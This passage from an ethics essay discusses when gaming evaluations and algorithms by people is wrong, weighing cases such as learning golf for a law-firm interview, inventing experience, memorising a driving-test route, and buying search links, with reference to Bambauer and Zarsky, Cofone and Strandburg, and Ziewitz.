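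Gaming a bad test may be excusable without being justified, harmless or admirable. For example, a father who lies to an unfair employer because his family is about to lose its home may deserve little blame, even if he should have told the truth.

Gaming a test isn't always wrong, even when the test has a legitimate aim. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) use "gaming" as a neutral term. They assume that the evaluator's criteria are legal and ethical, yet still describe gamers as ranging from parasitic to noble. One of their examples is home buyers who start using credit cards, and pay them off, just to build a credit history. This doesn't make the buyers more responsible borrowers, but they don't seem to wrong anyone by doing it.

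### Useless skills and false claims

Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish between changing your conduct and falsifying the information an evaluator receives. Leila changed her conduct. Martin, who applies to the same firm with a weak record, falsifies information by inventing two years of legal experience.

Leila's skill at golf is real, though it doesn't help her draft contracts. The firm may wrongly conclude from it that she grew up rich. She has no duty to correct that mistake, since the firm shouldn't be choosing lawyers by family background. If a partner asks where she learned to play and she invents a childhood at a country club, she is lying, though about something the firm shouldn't consider. That lie is worse than taking lessons but not as bad as what Martin did.

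Martin can't defend himself by pointing to the firm's prejudice, because a law firm is right to ask about experience and his clients will rely on it. We should judge each criterion separately. Otherwise, a single unfair interview question would excuse any lie on the application form.

But a person being assessed can mislead without falsifying anything. In one of Bambauer and Zarsky's examples, an algorithm estimates people's health partly from their food purchases, so a man buys carrots that he doesn't eat. The record of his purchases is accurate, but he bought the carrots only to create a false impression. If he also straps his fitness tracker to his dog, Bambauer and Zarsky aren't sure whether he is changing his conduct or giving false information.

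Gaming a test can also be wrong when the subject has a real skill and tells no lies. Colin can drive the centre's route, and he never claimed to know any other. His skill is as narrow as Leila's, but nobody depends on her having had a rich childhood, while other road users depend on a licensed driver being able to drive more than one route.

The medical student who memorises leaked exam answers resembles Colin. (Learning medical facts by heart is different, because doctors need them.) If the exam is sound and has no limit on how many people can pass, she takes no place from a rival, but she exposes patients to a doctor whose knowledge nobody has checked. She might have passed anyway, in which case patients come to less harm, but she can't be sure of that without taking the exam honestly.

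A student who does her coursework and receives an A for work that deserved a B has not gamed anything. Refusing the A would put her behind her classmates without lowering their grades. Most of the blame for the inflated grade belongs to the college. She would share it if she gave strict teachers bad ratings to punish them, or if she told an employer that her A put her near the top of the class when she knew that most of her classmates had one too.

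Leila serves society by frustrating the firm, while this student benefits by going along with her college at employers' expense.

### Deception that corrects a mistake

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) go further and defend some outright deception. They imagine a place where the policy is to release any prisoner who isn't a violent risk, but the algorithm predicts rearrest for any crime. One prisoner is unlikely to be violent but has a drug addiction, which makes rearrest likely. She lies about the addiction and is released, which is the correct decision under the policy. Cofone and Strandburg call this "socially beneficial error correction" and admit that it may be controversial.

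They also describe applicants for jobs or housing who change their names to avoid race or gender bias that an algorithm may have learned from past decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) likewise separates gaming from strategic error correction, which it counts as a social benefit.

The defence works much better for the applicants than for the prisoner. A name is irrelevant to whether someone will pay the rent, so the landlord doesn't need to know it. The prisoner's lie corrects a mistake only if she is right that she won't be violent. Suppose 100 prisoners with addictions tell the same lie, and 80 of them are harmless. The lies correct 80 mistakes, but they also release 20 violent people whom the algorithm would have kept in prison, though for the wrong reason. Each of the 20 may be as sure as she is that he won't be violent. So even if she turns out to be harmless,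 that is not enough to show that she was entitled to lie.

### Rivals who play fair

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that people who don't game a system end up subsidising those who do. Some don't game it because they lack the money or information, and others because they won't deceive anyone. Tax loopholes, for example, transfer wealth from cautious and virtuous people to bolder and less scrupulous ones. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, raise similar concerns about equality now that companies sell gaming as a service.

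Whether this counts against Leila depends on who loses a place to her. A weaker applicant who grew up playing golf had no fair claim to a job based on his upbringing. A strong applicant who couldn't afford lessons has a better grievance, but mainly against the firm, which would probably have chosen another golfer over that applicant if Leila hadn't applied.

Martin has no such answer. If he had told the truth, the job could have gone to an honest applicant with a slightly better record than his real one.

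Gaming a test can also harm bystanders. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that when large smuggling gangs learn what makes the police suspicious and change their habits, more of the searches fall on petty criminals and innocent drivers.

### Judging a test in your own favour

People who want to pass a test are poor judges of whether it is fair. If Leila is allowed to decide that golf is an illegitimate criterion, then Martin can decide the same about experience, and Colin can tell himself that driving tests are a racket.

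Search engine optimisers, consultants who help websites rank higher in search results, have to make judgments like this in their work. In 2011 The New York Times reported that the retailer JC Penney had risen in Google's results because irrelevant pages linked to its site, and Google pushed it down again. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) recounts the case in a summary of Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork among British consultants.

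Most decisions search engine optimization consultants make about what is acceptable are not clear-cut. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures* gives an example of where the line can fall. A client may pay to build an audience that links to its site, but not for the links themselves. Either way the client spends money to get links, but when it pays to build an audience, readers still decide for themselves whether the site deserves a link.

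Ziewitz concludes that sorting the people who use such systems into good and bad is too simple. He sees working out what is acceptable as a normal part of dealing with any system that ranks people, and says the company running it leaves much of this work to them. That seems a fair description of the consultants' position, but it doesn't settle whether a consultant should buy the links, and some purchases are easy to condemn. Ziewitz reports in *Interrupting Platforms* that optimisers now also help clients appear in chatbots' answers, so the problem is spreading.

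Google has an interest in what counts as gaming, because it writes the guidelines, imposes the penalties and makes money from the search results. Outsiders can be biased too. Bambauer and Zarsky expect people to call it cheating when the poor game a system and shrewd when the rich do something similar.

If subjects and evaluators both favour themselves, neither should be the sole judge of whether a test is fair. A subject who thinks a test is unfair should look for support in a standard that neither side wrote, such as discrimination law. She can also ask whether she would be willing to explain her conduct to her rivals and accept the same conduct from them. For example, Leila could recommend her golf teacher to the whole class, but Martin could hardly recommend inventing an employer.

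### Keeping a bad test alive

If good lawyers keep learning golf, the firm has little reason to change, because it still hires capable people and can cite Leila as evidence that its hiring is open.

If so many students took lessons that playing golf no longer indicated anything about their families, the firm might drop golf or replace it with something worse. Bambauer and Zarsky note that evaluators often respond to gaming by relying on traits that people can't easily change. For example, the firm could ask which school applicants attended at the age of ten, and a student programme couldn't help them with that.

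Open resistance puts more pressure on an evaluator than private coaching does. During the protests at Standing Rock in 2016, rumours spread that the police were using Facebook to identify protesters. More than a million users then marked themselves as present, which made the information useless. They were gaming the system in Bambauer and Zarsky's sense, and their objection to it was public.

This is a good reason for Leila to speak up once she is safely employed, but she didn't have to give up a career while waiting for the firm to reform. If her law school knows enough about the firm to run golf lessons, it can also complain, or stop the firm from recruiting on campus, at much less risk than a student would face.

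### When people disagree about the aim

The argument about blame works even when people don't agree on what society wants, and they often don't. It requires only that some aims, such as choosing lawyers by their parents' wealth, are ruled out on any serious view.

Harvard's choice between rewarding mastery and rewarding distinction is different, because reasonable people defend both. A student who prefers grading for mastery can campaign for it, but she can't treat the college's rules as a fraud that she is free to evade. Other cases fall in between. Laufer and colleagues list overly demanding hiring procedures among morally questionable tests, but an employer and an applicant could honestly disagree about how much is too much, so we should be slower to blame either of them.

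### Secret criteria

Evaluators often say that they must keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming. Cofone and Strandburg reply that evaluators have reasons to exaggerate this danger, because secrecy also hides bias and careless design. They argue that disclosing a criterion can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The criterion is a weak proxy for what the evaluator should be looking for.
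- The disclosure concerns something that subjects can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- The change improves their results without making them more deserving.

Suppose an employer prefers tall applicants for a job restocking shelves. An applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch tall can't game this criterion by learning about it, but she can object, for example, that short people have an advantage at the lower shelves. Keeping the criterion secret would therefore protect the employer only from her objection.

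When gaming is a danger, the evaluator may be able to find a better proxy. In another of their examples, a software company screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines, which anyone can do. If it looked at grades in software engineering courses instead, it could benefit from announcing it, because applicants would have to study. Evaluators can also disclose only part of a rule. Banks and credit bureaus reveal which facts they consider but not the exact weight of each.

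Some claims of secrecy go well beyond what the danger of gaming could justify. When reporters asked about devices that track mobile phones, a spokesperson for the Baltimore County police refused to disclose even the legal requirements for using them, saying that doing so might reveal how the police used the equipment. Knowing what permission the police need seems unlikely to help many criminals avoid detection.

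The four conditions are a useful check, but the third is easier to meet than it used to be. Cofone and Strandburg expect gaming to be too costly for many people. But a company that works out a rule once and sells the answer to thousands of customers can make gaming cheap for each of them.

Whether an evaluator with secret criteria can fairly complain of gaming depends on what it keeps secret. A medical board that publishes its syllabus but hides the questions has told students what to learn, so it can fairly complain if one of them steals the exam paper. A tax office can accuse someone of hiding income without revealing what made it suspicious. But if an evaluator can't state its complaint without embarrassing itself, the complaint is probably a poor one. To accuse Leila, the law firm would have to say that she led it to believe her family was rich, and so admit that it used golf as a sign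 of wealth.

Secrecy also makes it harder for subjects to judge a test fairly. Laufer and colleagues give the example of American colleges that choose students by "holistic review". This lets a college avoid saying what it means by aptitude, and leaves room to favour friends of its trustees. An applicant who hears about such favours may suspect that the whole process is rigged. If she is wrong, the college is partly responsible for her mistake. That might excuse her for paying a consultant to guess what the college wants to hear, but not for claiming a prize she never won, since she can tell that lying is wrong without knowing the criteria.

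When an evaluator keeps a test secret, that doesn't weaken anyone else's complaint about gaming it. Suppose the driving centre had kept its route secret and Colin had bought it from an examiner. A cyclist whom Colin later hit at an unfamiliar junction would have every right to object, even though the centre's owner, who wants high pass rates, might have little.
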